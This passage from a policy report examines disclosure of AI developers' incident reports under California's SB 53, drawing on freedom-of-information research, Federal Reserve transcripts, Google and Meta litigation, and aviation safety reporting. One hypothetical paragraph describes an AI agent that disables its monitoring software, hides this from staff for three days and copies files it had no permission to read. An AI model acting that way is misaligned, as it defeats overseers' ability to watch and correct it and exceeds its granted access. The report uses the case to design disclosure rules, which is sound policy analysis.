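| Harm test | None; the whole report is exempt | Withhold a passage only if its release would probably endanger the public, weaken a specific safeguard or reveal a trade secret |
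| Public-interest override | None | Release the passage anyway if the public's need to know outweighs the harm |
| Reasons for each redaction | None, because the state releases nothing | Mark each deletion with its ground and a one-sentence reason |
| Expiry date | None | End withholding after two years unless the state renews it in writing |
| Independent reviewer | None | Let a requester appeal to an official outside the office that holds the report |

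American law already contains each of these ideas. The 2016 chemicals law has a harm test and an expiry date for confidentiality claims. The statute that Congress passed after the *Milner* ruling requires the Defense Department to weigh the public interest before withholding security information. The Public Access Counselor in the Illinois Attorney General's office can issue binding decisions on records requests.

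A time limit can apply to an exemption itself or to each record it covers. California lawmakers have sometimes limited the exemption. For example, one for the investigation records of the state's police standards commission lasts only until January 1, 2027, according to BBK's *California Advanced Records Center Updates*. That forces the legislature to reconsider the rule. A time limit on each record, like the ten years for chemical claims, opens old reports even if the legislature never revisits the subject. An AI law would benefit from both, but the limit on each record does more for the public.

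Two years is a judgment call. It should give a developer time to fix a flaw and retire the affected model, while the report is still recent enough to inform decisions about later models. If a passage is about a weapon, the state could keep the passage secret by renewing the exemption for as long as the danger lasted.

Suppose an AI agent at a large developer disables part of the software that monitors it, hides this from staff for three days, and uses the time to copy files it had no permission to read. The developer judges that this materially increased catastrophic risk and reports it to California. Under SB 53 as it stands, a journalist who requests the report would receive none of it. A year later, the event may be counted with several others in an anonymous total.

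Under the narrower exemption, the state would delete the passage on how the agent disabled the monitor and give its reason for doing so. It would release the date, the type of behavior, the three days it took to notice, and the steps the developer took afterwards. Whether to release the company's name is the hardest decision. Embarrassment isn't a ground for withholding it, but companies might report less candidly if they expected immediate publicity. The state could reasonably withhold the name until the developer had fixed the flaw, if the statute explicitly allowed the delay and limited its length.

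## Whether disclosure duties change what gets written down

Critics of FOI laws have long argued that people write less, or less candidly, when outsiders may read their files. Researchers who looked for this chilling effect in Canadian and British government mostly didn't find it, but their methods would have missed much of it. The best measurements come from the US Federal Reserve, where officials prepared more and disagreed less once they knew the public would read their words. Courts have found that Google, facing lawsuits, went much further to keep candid discussion out of its records. AI developers are in a position closer to Google's than to a government ministry's.

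### Why the claim is hard to test

A chilling effect may lead an official to write a blander memo, destroy it later, or never write one at all. Some critics make the stronger claim that officials' advice and decisions also get worse. Records can suffer even if advice doesn't, since an official can give a minister frank advice in person and write nothing down. This does the minister little harm but makes the decision much harder for others to check later.

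A researcher can count the memos in a file, but can't count any that went unwritten because of an FOI law. Other things also changed as these laws spread. For example, officials moved from paper files to email and mobile phones.

Witnesses have reasons to exaggerate or deny the effect of FOI on record-keeping. Ministers who want wider exemptions gain by claiming that the law has silenced their advisers. Officials who avoid writing things down may be breaking record-keeping rules, so they have a reason to deny it. Gus O'Donnell, formerly Britain's most senior civil servant, said that FOI had "hamstrung" government, but according to the research group Democratic Audit, he could offer only isolated examples when pressed, one of them hypothetical.

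### Canadian files before and after 1983

Canada's federal Access to Information Act took effect in 1983. Jay Gilbert argued in *Access Denied* (2000) that some departments had responded by changing the form and content of their documents. Archivists at Canada's National Archives tested that idea by comparing similar records from before and after 1983, and they expected to find a chill (Badgley, Dixon and Dozois, *In Search of the Chill*, 2003).

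Disclosure duties mostly didn't change what was written in these Canadian government files. Files on 24 aircraft contained the same kinds of information throughout the period. Files on Prime Minister Brian Mulroney's visit to Moscow in 1993 were as detailed as those on Pierre Trudeau's in 1971, and included notes of conversations between leaders. Public Works files contained embarrassing material, such as a memo on a decision to push ahead with the first phase of a Banff National Park project because a pending environmental assessment might impede the second.

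A fisheries committee kept much briefer minutes in the 1980s and 1990s than in the two decades before, and an environmental advisory council's minutes were mostly shorter after 1985. Badgley and colleagues attribute this to administrative needs and the style of the note-takers, because they found no direct evidence that the Act was responsible. But a note-taker who left things out to avoid publicity is unlikely to have recorded the reason. Any chilling effect should also show most clearly in minutes of discussions, so this part of the study doesn't settle whether the Act had one.

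Badgley and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that the archivists saw only records that departments had kept and sent to the archives. They also describe a case in which officials destroyed records to prevent requests under the Act. In May 1989 the Canadian Blood Committee, which dealt with national policy on blood supplies, voted unanimously to destroy the tapes and transcripts of its meetings. The decision came to light because the committee had written it down, and a public inquiry received that record in 1995.

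In October 2015 Elizabeth Denham, British Columbia's information commissioner, reported more recent destruction of records. A former ministerial aide had complained that a colleague deleted the aide's emails after someone requested records about a highway where many Indigenous women had disappeared or been murdered. Denham found that staff "triple deleted" emails by moving them to the deleted folder, emptying the folder, and then removing the backup copies that the system would have kept for 14 days. The colleague denied under oath having deleted the emails and later pleaded guilty to misleading Denham. Denham also found that the premier's deputy chief of staff had kept none of her own sent emails.

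Denham was investigating complaints, so her report proves that officials destroyed records but not how often. The archivists examined ordinary files that had survived, so their findings and hers could both be right. Forsyth's *Access Law and Lost Records*, a commentary on the archivists' study, similarly concluded that no substantial body of evidence proved a chill, but that officials did use tactics to resist access.

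### What British officials told researchers

The UK's Freedom of Information Act came fully into force in 2005. Hazell, Worthy and Glover, of the Constitution Unit at University College London, published the first systematic evaluation of it in 2010, *The impact of the Freedom of Information Act on central government*. The Unit, a research center, interviewed many officials about the Act. Its *Evaluating Freedom of Information* later listed the chilling effect among the "powerful myths" that the Unit's research had challenged. Civil Service World's *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20* reports that some officials even took record keeping more seriously because of the Act.

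But "myth" is too strong. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2012) noted that the same interviews suggested written records were sometimes less full and frank than the advice itself. This weaker form of the chilling effect is the one that matters to outsiders. Worthy and Hazell, in *Disruptive or beneficial?* (2016), accept that government records have become worse, but they blame email and mobile phones. They may be right, though interviews can't easily separate the effects of technology from those of disclosure duties.

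The House of Commons Justice Committee heard from former ministers and senior officials in 2012 and could not conclude "with any certainty" that the Freedom of Information Act had produced a chilling effect. It did accept that there might be a problem "at least of perception" at the highest levels, according to Local Government Lawyer's *MPs reject wholesale reforms to FOI regime despite "chilling effect" claims*. When the committee published *Post-legislative scrutiny of the Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2012), its chairman said that the existing protections for policy discussions were sufficient if officials used them properly.

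The Independent Commission on Freedom of Information (2016) received more than 30,000 written responses, but 29,334 of them came through one campaign website and none came from a central government department. The responses show strong public support for the Act, but not whether officials were writing fewer memos. Worthy and Hazell report that the commission found the Act "generally working well" and still recommended somewhat stronger exemptions for policy formulation.

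The studies disagree largely because each could detect a different kind of missing record.

| Evidence | Would it reveal a record nobody wrote? | Would it reveal a blander record? | Would it reveal a destroyed record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian archivists' comparison of files | Only if the whole file became thinner | Yes, if the older files were franker | Only if someone wrote down the decision |
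| British Columbia complaints | Rarely | No | Yes |
| UK interviews with officials | Only if officials admitted it | Only if officials admitted it | Only if officials admitted it |
| UK reviews of 2012 and 2016 | Only if witnesses gave examples | Only if witnesses gave examples | Only if witnesses gave examples |

### The committee that discovered its own transcripts

The US Federal Reserve offers a better test, because staff taped its interest-rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, both before and after members knew that transcripts would be published. Staff had recorded the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were erased. In October 1993, while the Fed was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts and later extended the policy to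 new ones, with a five-year delay.

Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said when they thought their words were private with what they said when they expected publication. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) tested that warning on 72 meetings held between 1989 and 1997, recording whether each member voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposal. They used spoken opinions rather than votes because members often argued against a proposal and then voted for it. After 1993, members became less willing to disagree about both the interest rate and the signal the committee gave about its next move.

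*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) uses the same data to compare two periods of 32 meetings each. Voting members voiced 48 disagreements from 1989 to 1992 and 27 from 1994 to 1997. Among the governors, the number fell from 17 to 5. Swank and colleagues doubt that monetary policy decisions had simply become easier, since the committee changed interest rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one. Still, a simple comparison of two periods can't exclude other causes.

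Some of the disagreement may have moved to private meetings. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, wrote that the governors held "a serious exchange of ideas" with Greenspan the day before the committee met, in contrast to the prepared presentations at the recorded meeting. The regional presidents didn't attend, so they missed part of the real debate. Swank and colleagues had predicted this shift with a mathematical model of experts who want to look competent. But their evidence is anecdotal, and they had no measure of how much private discussion there was before 1993.

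### More preparation and more conformity

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked at how members spoke as well as whether they disagreed. They used software to count words, questions and numbers and to identify the topics each member covered. Their main sample was the 19 members serving when the secret came out, over the four years before and the four years after.

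In each meeting, members first presented their prepared views of the economy and then debated interest rates. After 1993, the average member spoke 30% more words in the policy debate but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also cited 45% more numbers. The debate had become more like a series of prepared speeches. However, the Fed began lightly editing transcripts at about the same time and may have removed some short interruptions.

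Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with more experienced ones to isolate the effect of publicity. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more. The comparison also removes influences that affected everyone at a given meeting, such as a recession.

In the economic discussion, newcomers increased their use of numbers more than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed did, by 48% of the average before 1993. They also raised a wider range of topics, which suggests that they were preparing more. In the policy debate, newcomers cut back on questions more than the veterans did, by about half the earlier average, and kept closer to their colleagues' topics. A test that used October 1990 as a false date for the change found no similar pattern.

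The evidence that newcomers disagreed less is weaker. Hansen and colleagues estimated disagreement from the topics members discussed, and the difference between newcomers and veterans was only 3.5% of the earlier average. They found no clear difference when they used Meade and Stasavage's record of actual disagreements instead.

So publicity brought both more preparation and more conformity, often from the same people. To weigh the two, Hansen and colleagues measured whether the topics one member raised came up later in other members' remarks. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, including with Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as important as the loss of candor. That's plausible, but members can take up a colleague's topic without making better decisions.

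*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) uses a statistical model of 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how often members recommended the right policy for the state of the economy. Publicity reduced disagreement, especially among governors, but it improved recommendations overall, with better ones in recessions and worse ones in booms. In the model, the gain comes mainly from members hiding their personal leanings toward high or low rates to look competent. This result depends on the model's assumptions about what the right policy was, but it is a good reason not to assume that every disagreement lost to publicity contained a useful insight.

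The Fed evidence probably understates how much disclosure duties could change what gets written down at a company. Committee members could choose blander words, but their meetings were still recorded. An employee who doubts that a new AI model is safe can raise the concern in a phone call and leave no record.

### What courts found about Google's chats

A company's internal messages usually become public through lawsuits, because each side can demand relevant documents from the other. For years, Google set many employees' chats to disappear after 24 hours unless someone in the conversation turned history on. When Epic Games sued Google in 2020 over Google's app store, the law required Google to preserve relevant messages, but Google left each employee to decide which chats to save.

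Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had intended to keep chats out of its litigation with Epic. He told the jury it could assume the missing messages would have hurt Google, and the jury decided for Epic. In 2024, in a separate case over Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta wrote of Google's efforts to "avoid creating a paper trail for regulators and litigants". Google had also trained employees to add lawyers to sensitive emails, which made it easier to claim that the emails were confidential legal advice. Mehta criticized the company but imposed no penalty for the lost chats.

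This is stronger evidence of a chill than anything from the FOI studies, because the judges could examine Google's settings and training materials and hear its employees testify. But the cause was fear of lawsuits, not a legal duty to publish chats. AI developers face the same kind of lawsuits, and a disclosure mandate adds another legal risk from internal messages. If a developer has published a commitment, the state can use an engineer's message saying the company broke it as evidence.

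### What employees alleged about Meta's research

The allegations against Meta concern research as well as messages. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies of how Instagram affected teenagers. In September 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that current and former employees had given documents to Congress and alleged that, after the leak, Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. The lawyers allegedly suggested that researchers could involve a lawyer to keep sensitive work confidential, or describe their findings more vaguely. Two former researchers repeated the main allegations before a Senate subcommittee.

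In one case, researchers said a manager ordered them to delete a recording in which a German teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Meta replied that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It said the employees had used a few examples to construct a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

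The 180 studies show that research continued, but not whether lawyers changed the questions or softened the conclusions, which is the more serious allegation. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not keep certain legal advice about its research on teenagers confidential, because the advice appeared aimed at limiting the company's liability by blocking or altering findings. Meta described the advice as routine and said it had not destroyed any findings.

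### Tests nobody ran and results nobody shared

Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (2025), place such conduct in a longer history that includes tobacco, drug and chemical companies. They describe four ways a company can keep risks hidden. It can influence what research is done, control who sees the results, shape whether people trust the evidence, or avoid acknowledging the risk. The difference between the first two matters most for a disclosure law.

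Suppose staff at an AI developer suspect that a new model could help attackers shut down a power grid. Their managers could refuse to pay for a test, and nobody would know whether the suspicion was right. They could run the test but discuss the result only on a call, leaving no written record of it. Or they could write a full report and keep it inside the company.

A regulator with the power to demand documents could obtain the written report, but it would need a witness to learn about the call. If the developer never ran the test, only a rule requiring the test, or an outsider able to run it, could produce the result. Because SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests, skipping a test that might go badly is safer for a company than running it and reporting the result.

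Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of remedy, two of which are in tension. Limiting confidentiality would make more existing research public. Expanding legal privileges could encourage companies to study their own risks, because the findings would be harder to use against them in court. A legislature could reasonably use both if it protected voluntary research into new dangers and required companies to disclose the tests behind a decision to release a model.

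### Duties to document

The most direct remedy is to require that records be created. After Denham's report, British Columbia amended its law in 2017 to require government bodies to document their decisions. But the province left supervision to a government records officer instead of the independent commissioner, which makes the duty easier to neglect.

Such a duty seems to work when it is specific, set in law, and ignoring it would make officials' own work harder. Canada's Aeronautics Act required the transport department to keep records on aircraft, and staff needed them to check that each plane was safe to fly. Those files stayed just as detailed after 1983.

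Companies can more easily satisfy a general duty to document decisions by writing a tidy account that leaves out disagreements. A law for AI developers should therefore specify the records they must keep. For each model release, it could require a signed list of the safety tests the company started, those it abandoned, any written or spoken objections from the staff responsible for safety, and the reason for going ahead. If a manager signed a form reporting no objections when staff had raised three, the company would have made a statement that the state could prove false.

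The original version of New York's RAISE Act contained a useful rule of this kind, which would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for an outsider to repeat them. It goes further than SB 53's requirement to keep the full text of redacted documents, because it covers the testing behind those documents.

### Retention rules

A retention rule works best when employees don't have to decide which messages matter. Since 2013, the US National Archives has offered federal agencies a method called Capstone, under which they keep senior officials' email based on their jobs. Google's disappearing chats, by contrast, were deleted unless someone acted to save them.

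Employees covered by a retention rule can still move their conversations to another channel. US securities firms must keep their business communications, yet many bankers and traders discussed deals over WhatsApp and personal text messages. Since December 2021, the Securities and Exchange Commission has imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on over 100 firms for failing to keep such messages. Even a strict rule didn't stop the practice, but a regulator with the power to investigate was able to find it. A retention rule without inspections would mainly affect employees who comply voluntarily.

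### What aviation gives up for candor

Aviation instead makes it safer to be honest. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting reports of near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the collection. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, whose analysts may call for more information. The analysts then remove names and other identifying details. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection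 does not cover accidents or crimes.

The public doesn't see the original reports or the names, but it still learns a great deal. NASA publishes many of the edited accounts in a searchable database, and a separate federal board investigates accidents and publishes its findings. California also keeps incident reports secret, but the public will learn far less from its annual summaries.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points to aviation as a model for AI and proposes that developers report near misses as well as harm. Reports on risks and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts and the other developers that take part, while only governments would receive the more commercially sensitive details of how companies build their models. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any, which gives companies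 a reason to join.

Two features of aviation's reporting system would be hard to copy. Removing a pilot's name from a report usually hides who made the mistake, because thousands of pilots fly similar planes, but there are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name would do little to disguise it. Aviation also protects individuals who report, while the AI laws require companies to report incidents. A company's lawyers would still review its report before it was filed. A confidential channel for individual engineers, run by a body that can't penalize their employer, would be closer to NASA's system. This channel should supplement mandatory reporting of serious incidents, since voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is.

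### What to expect inside AI developers

The AI laws don't require companies to publish their internal messages, so the chilling effect should be more selective than at the Federal Reserve. Companies will probably produce more formal documents because the laws require them. Candid internal writing could become rarer because it may contradict those documents.

| Record | Expected change | What an outsider could look for |
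|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, policies and approval forms | More of them, with increasingly similar wording | Passages that several developers share, and new policies without new thresholds or tests |
| Scores on routine tests | More numbers and better-prepared reports | More results per model, with enough detail for others to repeat the tests |
| Written objections from safety staff | Fewer, or milder | Former employees describe disputes that the company's release records omit |
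| Tests that might produce bad news | Fewer, or less demanding | A test disappears from successive reports without an explanation, or outside testers find a danger the developer never checked for |
| Discussion of possible incidents | More calls and disappearing messages | Lawsuits reveal short deletion periods or routine copying of lawyers |

Developers will almost certainly produce more formal documents. Their staff will probably put fewer objections in writing, but the size of that drop is harder to predict because the Fed evidence concerns speech and Google's conduct may not be typical. Raw test results should stay on record more often than opinions about them. Engineers' software often saves results automatically, and engineers need these logs to compare model versions, much as Canadian inspectors needed the aircraft files.

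None of these signs is proof. A developer may drop a test because every recent model gets a perfect score, and two companies may use the same wording because they copied it from the statute. Regulators should ask for the reason when a test disappears. They could also ask each developer how many catastrophic-risk tests it started, finished and reported for each model. Suppose a developer started 60 tests for one model and reported 50, then reported only 20 for the next. If it had started 60 again, the regulator would know to ask for the other 40. If it had started only 20, the regulator would need to find out which risks the developer had stopped testing for.

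## Journalists and others who turn disclosures into public knowledge

Journalists file only a few percent of FOI requests to the US government. Most requesters want a file about themselves or information that helps their business, and they usually don't share what they learn. Journalists matter more than their share of requests suggests because they publish what they find. AI developers' disclosures need similar intermediaries, since few people will read a system card of 100 pages or more. But these intermediaries have no right to demand records from a developer, and the public learned several important facts about AI developers in 2026 through channels that the new laws don't cover.

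### Who makes FOI requests

Congress wrote FOIA with journalists in mind, after years of lobbying by press associations, but businesses soon became heavy users. Margaret Kwoka's *FOIA, Inc* (2016), the first in-depth academic study of commercial requesters, drew on data from six federal agencies. Her shorter follow-up, *Inside FOIA, Inc* (2016), reports that in 2013 they filed 69% of the requests at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 79% at the EPA and 85% at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

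Most of this business is routine. Consultants ask the EPA about environmental hazards at an address before a client buys the property. Firms that vet companies for investors ask the SEC whether it holds investigative files on a particular company. The SEC's chief FOIA officer told Kwoka that these firms learn as much from a "no records" reply as from documents, because it suggests the company is not in trouble. So some of the "no records" replies that lower the federal rate of full grants gave requesters the information they wanted.

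Other companies request records in bulk and sell access to them. Taxpayers cover most of the cost. The FDA spent about $33.6 million on FOIA in 2013 and recovered about $328,000 in fees from commercial requesters.

But commercial requests don't dominate everywhere. Kwoka (2022) later presented figures for 60 agencies that received 73% of all federal requests in fiscal 2016. Two-thirds of the requests these agencies received came from people seeking their own files or from their lawyers, and most of those concerned immigration. Businesses filed 8% and news media 2%, though Kwoka could not identify the requester in another 23% of cases.

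Other researchers have reached quite different figures for journalists. *Tale of two requesters* (Wagner and Cuillier, 2024) reviews several of the American estimates. Official Canadian figures appear in the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *Observations on the state of the access to information system (2024-2025)*.

| Requests covered | Who counted | Journalists' share | Largest known group |
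|---|---|---|---|
| 60 US federal agencies, fiscal 2016 | Kwoka | 2% to 3% | People seeking their own files, 67% |
| 85 US federal agencies | Galka (2016) | 7.6% | Businesses and lawyers, 57% |
| 17 US federal agencies, one month | Coalition of Journalists for Open Government (2006) | 5.8% | Commercial requesters, 61% |
| 21 US state environmental agencies, 2014 | Fink (2018) | 1.1% | Commercial requesters, 80% in Pennsylvania |
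| Estimates by 287 records officers, many state or local | Kimball (2012) | About 20% | Not given |
| All Canadian federal institutions, 2024–25 | Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada | 2.9% | Businesses, 46% |
| The same, without the immigration department | Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada | 16.5% | Members of the public, 36% |

Much of the disagreement over journalists' share of requests comes from which requests each researcher includes in the total. In Canada, the immigration department receives 83% of all requests, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Access to Information and Privacy Statistical Report for 2024–2025 Fiscal Year* excludes the department because most of its requests concern clients' immigration applications. Canadian journalists filed roughly 5,900 requests that year, only a few hundred of them to that department. Excluding people's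 requests for their own files from Kwoka's American figures similarly raises the journalists' share, to between 6% and 8%, which is close to the two other federal counts.

The records officers' estimate of 20% is the outlier. It may reflect the larger role of local reporters in local government, but officers may also remember journalists' requests better because those requests take more work.

Journalists also concentrate their requests on certain agencies. In Kwoka's data, they filed 30% of the requests at the office of the Secretary of Defense and 21% at the Secret Service. An agency that handles mostly immigration files can improve its statistics by training staff for those files, but that training does little to help a reporter who wants internal memos.

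### For-profit requesters get more of what they ask for

Wagner and Cuillier surveyed 330 Americans who had made public records requests at any level of government. They recruited 113 through MuckRock, a nonprofit that helps people file requests, 109 through mailing lists and social media, and 108 from agencies' own logs of requesters. They classified 240 respondents as public-interest requesters (journalists, academics, nonprofits and private citizens) and 69 as for-profit requesters (businesses and lawyers), and left out 21 who fit neither group.

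For-profit requesters reported getting their records more often. On the survey's five-point scale from "never" to "every time", each step up was associated with 63% higher odds that the respondent was a for-profit requester. After a refusal, for-profit requesters were also more likely to sue, while public-interest requesters were more likely to appeal, which costs less. Yet for-profit requesters had less faith that FOI laws improve government or everyday life.

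Public-interest requesters also had more trouble with the exemptions for trade secrets and national security, while for-profit requesters had more trouble with the one for privacy. Trade secrets and security are two of the main grounds on which AI developers can redact their published documents, so the readers who most want to inform the public may face the same obstacles.

These results don't prove that agencies favor businesses. A company that requests the same inspection form every month knows the form exists and seldom embarrasses anyone by asking for it. A journalist often has to guess what records an agency holds and may be looking for evidence of misconduct. The survey didn't compare the two groups' success with identical requests. It also relied on people's memories and included too few commercial requesters.

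The same survey suggests that people who file public-interest requests tend to be well-off. About 68% of respondents earned more than $80,000, and 88% had at least a bachelor's degree (Cuillier 2026, *The Document Divide*). The sample isn't representative of all requesters, and especially not of the immigrants who file most federal requests, but it fits the idea that most people depend on someone else to use these laws for them.

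### How one request reaches many people

A Mexican nonprofit used the country's FOI law to find out who received money from the largest federal farm subsidy program. The program was meant to help poor farmers, but its main beneficiaries were rich ones. According to *Right to information laws* (Martini, 2014), an evidence review for the anti-corruption group Transparency International, the agriculture minister lost his job and the government later limited who could receive the subsidy. In FOI statistics, the nonprofit's requests would count the same as a few people's requests for their own files.

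Reporters routinely use records this way. Wagner and Cuillier cite research showing that 90% of the entries in a leading American contest for investigative journalism drew on public records. They also repeat an estimate that each dollar spent on such journalism brings society $287 in benefits. That figure comes from James Hamilton's *Democracy's Detectives* (2016) and concerns one successful newspaper series on the failures of North Carolina's probation system. It shows how much a good investigation can be worth but doesn't measure the average benefit.

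Politicians rely on intermediaries too. In *Written Evidence*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in June 2026, Worthy estimates that only 20 to 30 members of the House of Commons use FOI regularly. Others use information that journalists, campaigners and constituents have requested. Several members, for instance, have used data that the British Dental Association obtained. The officials who receive AI developers' reports may likewise learn more about the public reports from a news story than from the reports themselves.

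Freedom of information requests sometimes make leaks possible. British journalists and campaigners spent years requesting details of the expenses that members of Parliament claimed. Parliament was preparing an edited version for release in 2009 when someone sold the full files to *The Daily Telegraph*. Without the requests, nobody would have compiled the files in a form that someone could leak. The edited version left out members' addresses, which would have hidden how some had changed which home they listed as their second in order to claim more. The scandal ended several careers, and some members went to prison.

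### What delay and cost do to journalism

Slow replies are usually a bigger problem for a reporter asking why a bridge closed last week than for a business that requests the same records every month and can plan around the delay. An adaptation of research by mySociety, a British civic technology group, found that the legal time limit, 20 to 30 days in many countries, deters most reporters. According to GIJN's *How Well Do Online Freedom of Information Tools Actually Work?*, journalists also turn to leaks because they are quicker, and avoid websites that publish every answer because a rival could see the story first. FOI therefore suits long investigations better than daily news, especially since replies often miss the legal deadline.

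Agencies can also close a request before they answer it. *People are requesting more government records than ever* (Massoglia, 2026) describes how some send a letter asking whether the requester is still interested, then close the case within days if nobody replies. A freelance reporter is more likely to miss such a letter than a law firm with a clerk to watch the mail.

Fees have a similar effect. Under federal law, journalists and scholars pay only for copies, and the first 100 pages are free. Commercial requesters also pay for search and review. State and local charges can be much higher. Cuillier reports that when Florida agencies charge for copies, the average bill is $1,650. A few huge bills probably raise that average, but a small newspaper can't know in advance whether it will get one.

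Suing costs even more. Columbia Journalism Review's *Too many FOIA requests, too little transparency* quotes one requester who thinks that whether an agency processes a request at all now depends on litigation. News organizations make up only 1% to 2% of those who sue under FOIA, according to Kwoka (2015).

Newsrooms have also lost much of their capacity to persist with records requests. *Dark deserts* (2025) reports that the United States has lost 3,300 newspapers since 2005, along with 45,000 journalists, or 60% of the news workforce. Poynter, a journalism institute, reported that in a 2025 survey of 51 journalists at state and regional outlets, 55% named the delays, denials and cost of records requests as a major challenge. The sample is small, and journalists with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

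Persistent reporters can still succeed when officials withhold records. When the Associated Press investigated the companies that profit from prison labor, its reporters filed records requests in every state, and officials denied or ignored most of them. The series still won a major prize in 2025, according to a University of Florida (2026) survey report. The reporters had other ways to get the story, such as following trucks that left prison farms. Reporters can't use that kind of observation to learn what an AI model does inside its developer's offices.

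### Whether transparency needs a free press

Publishing a document is only the first of three steps toward holding someone to account. Lindstedt and Naurin (2005), in *Transparency and Corruption: The Conditional Significance of a Free Press*, call this step transparency, which means that people can get the information. The second step is publicity, which means that many people learn of it, and the third is accountability, which means that someone faces consequences.

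Their model treats a corrupt official as making a calculation. The official takes a bribe if

benefit of the bribe > probability of being held accountable × cost of being held accountable.

Suppose an official is offered a $10,000 bribe over a contract and would lose $100,000 in earnings if exposed and punished. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected loss is $5,000, so the bribe is worth taking. At 20%, the expected loss is $20,000, which is more than the bribe. Putting the contract online changes nothing if nobody reads it, because the chance stays at 5%.

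In Lindstedt and Naurin's study of 107 countries, greater press freedom went with less corruption only where elections were reasonably free (above about 6 on a ten-point scale) or people had enough schooling. They found that a free press needs voters who can understand the news and remove the people responsible. Because the paper used press freedom as its measure of transparency, it does not show that transparency works only where the press is free, although it is often taken as proof of that. *The Impact of Democracy and Press Freedom on Corruption*, a later study of about 170 countries, found that elections, in turn, helped to control corruption only where the press had some freedom.

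The most direct evidence that disclosure needs a free press is Žuffová's (2020) cross-country study, *Do FOI laws and open government data deliver as anti-corruption policies?* She found that the link between open government data and lower corruption depended on media quality and internet freedom. Governments publish open data without waiting for a request, so it resembles the AI mandates more closely than FOI does. She also found that fair elections, independent courts and economic development mattered far more than access to information.

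All this evidence is correlational, because researchers can't assign a free press to some countries and not others. Countries with a free press also tend to be richer and have better courts. Causation may also run the other way, since honest governments have less reason to silence reporters.

Another problem is that most of these studies measure corruption with surveys of how corrupt a country seems. Vadlamannati and Cooray (2017), in *Transparency Pays?*, studied 132 countries from 1990 to 2011 and found that perceived corruption rose after a country adopted an FOI law, and rose more where the media were freer. They attribute the rise to the exposure of more corrupt acts, and perceptions improved the longer the law had been in place. Judging the AI laws by the number of scandals could be misleading for the same reason, since more bad news in the first years may mean that the laws are working.

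The American press is legally free to report on AI companies. It is less certain that enough people have the skill, money and independence to do it, or that anyone will act on what they report.

### Who reads AI developers' documents

The closest equivalent of the FOI reporter is the specialist journalist who covers AI companies full time. These reporters have sources inside the companies, and their stories reach people who don't read system cards. Most cover funding, products and politics as well as safety, so they have little time for a long technical document on the day a model is released.

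Independent analysts do more of that reading. The best known is probably Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional card player who writes a newsletter about AI. When a developer releases a major model, he often goes through its system card section by section, quoting the passages he thinks matter and pointing out what the developer left out. He works mostly from public documents, so he has little access that a company could withdraw. But his readers already follow AI closely, and public scrutiny is fragile when it depends on one person's judgment and stamina.

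University researchers are slower and more systematic. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on a fixed list of questions, which lets readers compare them. Campaign groups look specifically for failures, and some have already alleged that developers broke their own published commitments. These groups have the strongest motive to read closely, but also to interpret what they find as unfavorably as possible.

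AI intermediaries usually know more about the technology than FOI reporters do, but less about getting records. An FOI reporter learns which office holds a file, how to word a request and when to appeal. Those skills are of little use with a company that has no duty to release records to the public, though they would help in getting administrative files from the agencies that enforce the AI laws.

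Nearly all of them have financial conflicts of interest. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to pay for the news company Axios to open newsrooms in four more cities. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, licenses its articles to OpenAI, while *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI for using its articles without permission. Percy Liang, who heads the Stanford center behind the transparency index, co-founded an AI company. Many campaign groups and some specialist publications depend on a small group of philanthropists who worry about AI risk. Newspapers that cover city hall also have conflicts, such as revenue from official notices, but city governments rarely pay for newsrooms.

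Concealing a source of funding can do more damage than the funding itself. Epoch AI, a research group whose estimates journalists often cite, built a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath. In December 2024 OpenAI announced an impressive score on it. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems. Epoch later said it should have pushed harder for the right to tell people sooner.

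Access creates a subtler conflict because companies decide who gets an interview, an early look at a model or an invitation to a briefing. Fear of damaging a relationship can discourage questions even where people have a legal right to ask. GIJN's article describes a 2011 survey of 705 Scottish civil society groups in which nearly half worried that an FOI request would harm their working or funding relationship with the public body. An AI researcher who needs a developer's cooperation for the next project has the same worry, without a legal right to request the information.

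Critics can face more direct pressure. In 2025, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it. The groups called this intimidation. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding them.

### How eight facts about AI developers became public

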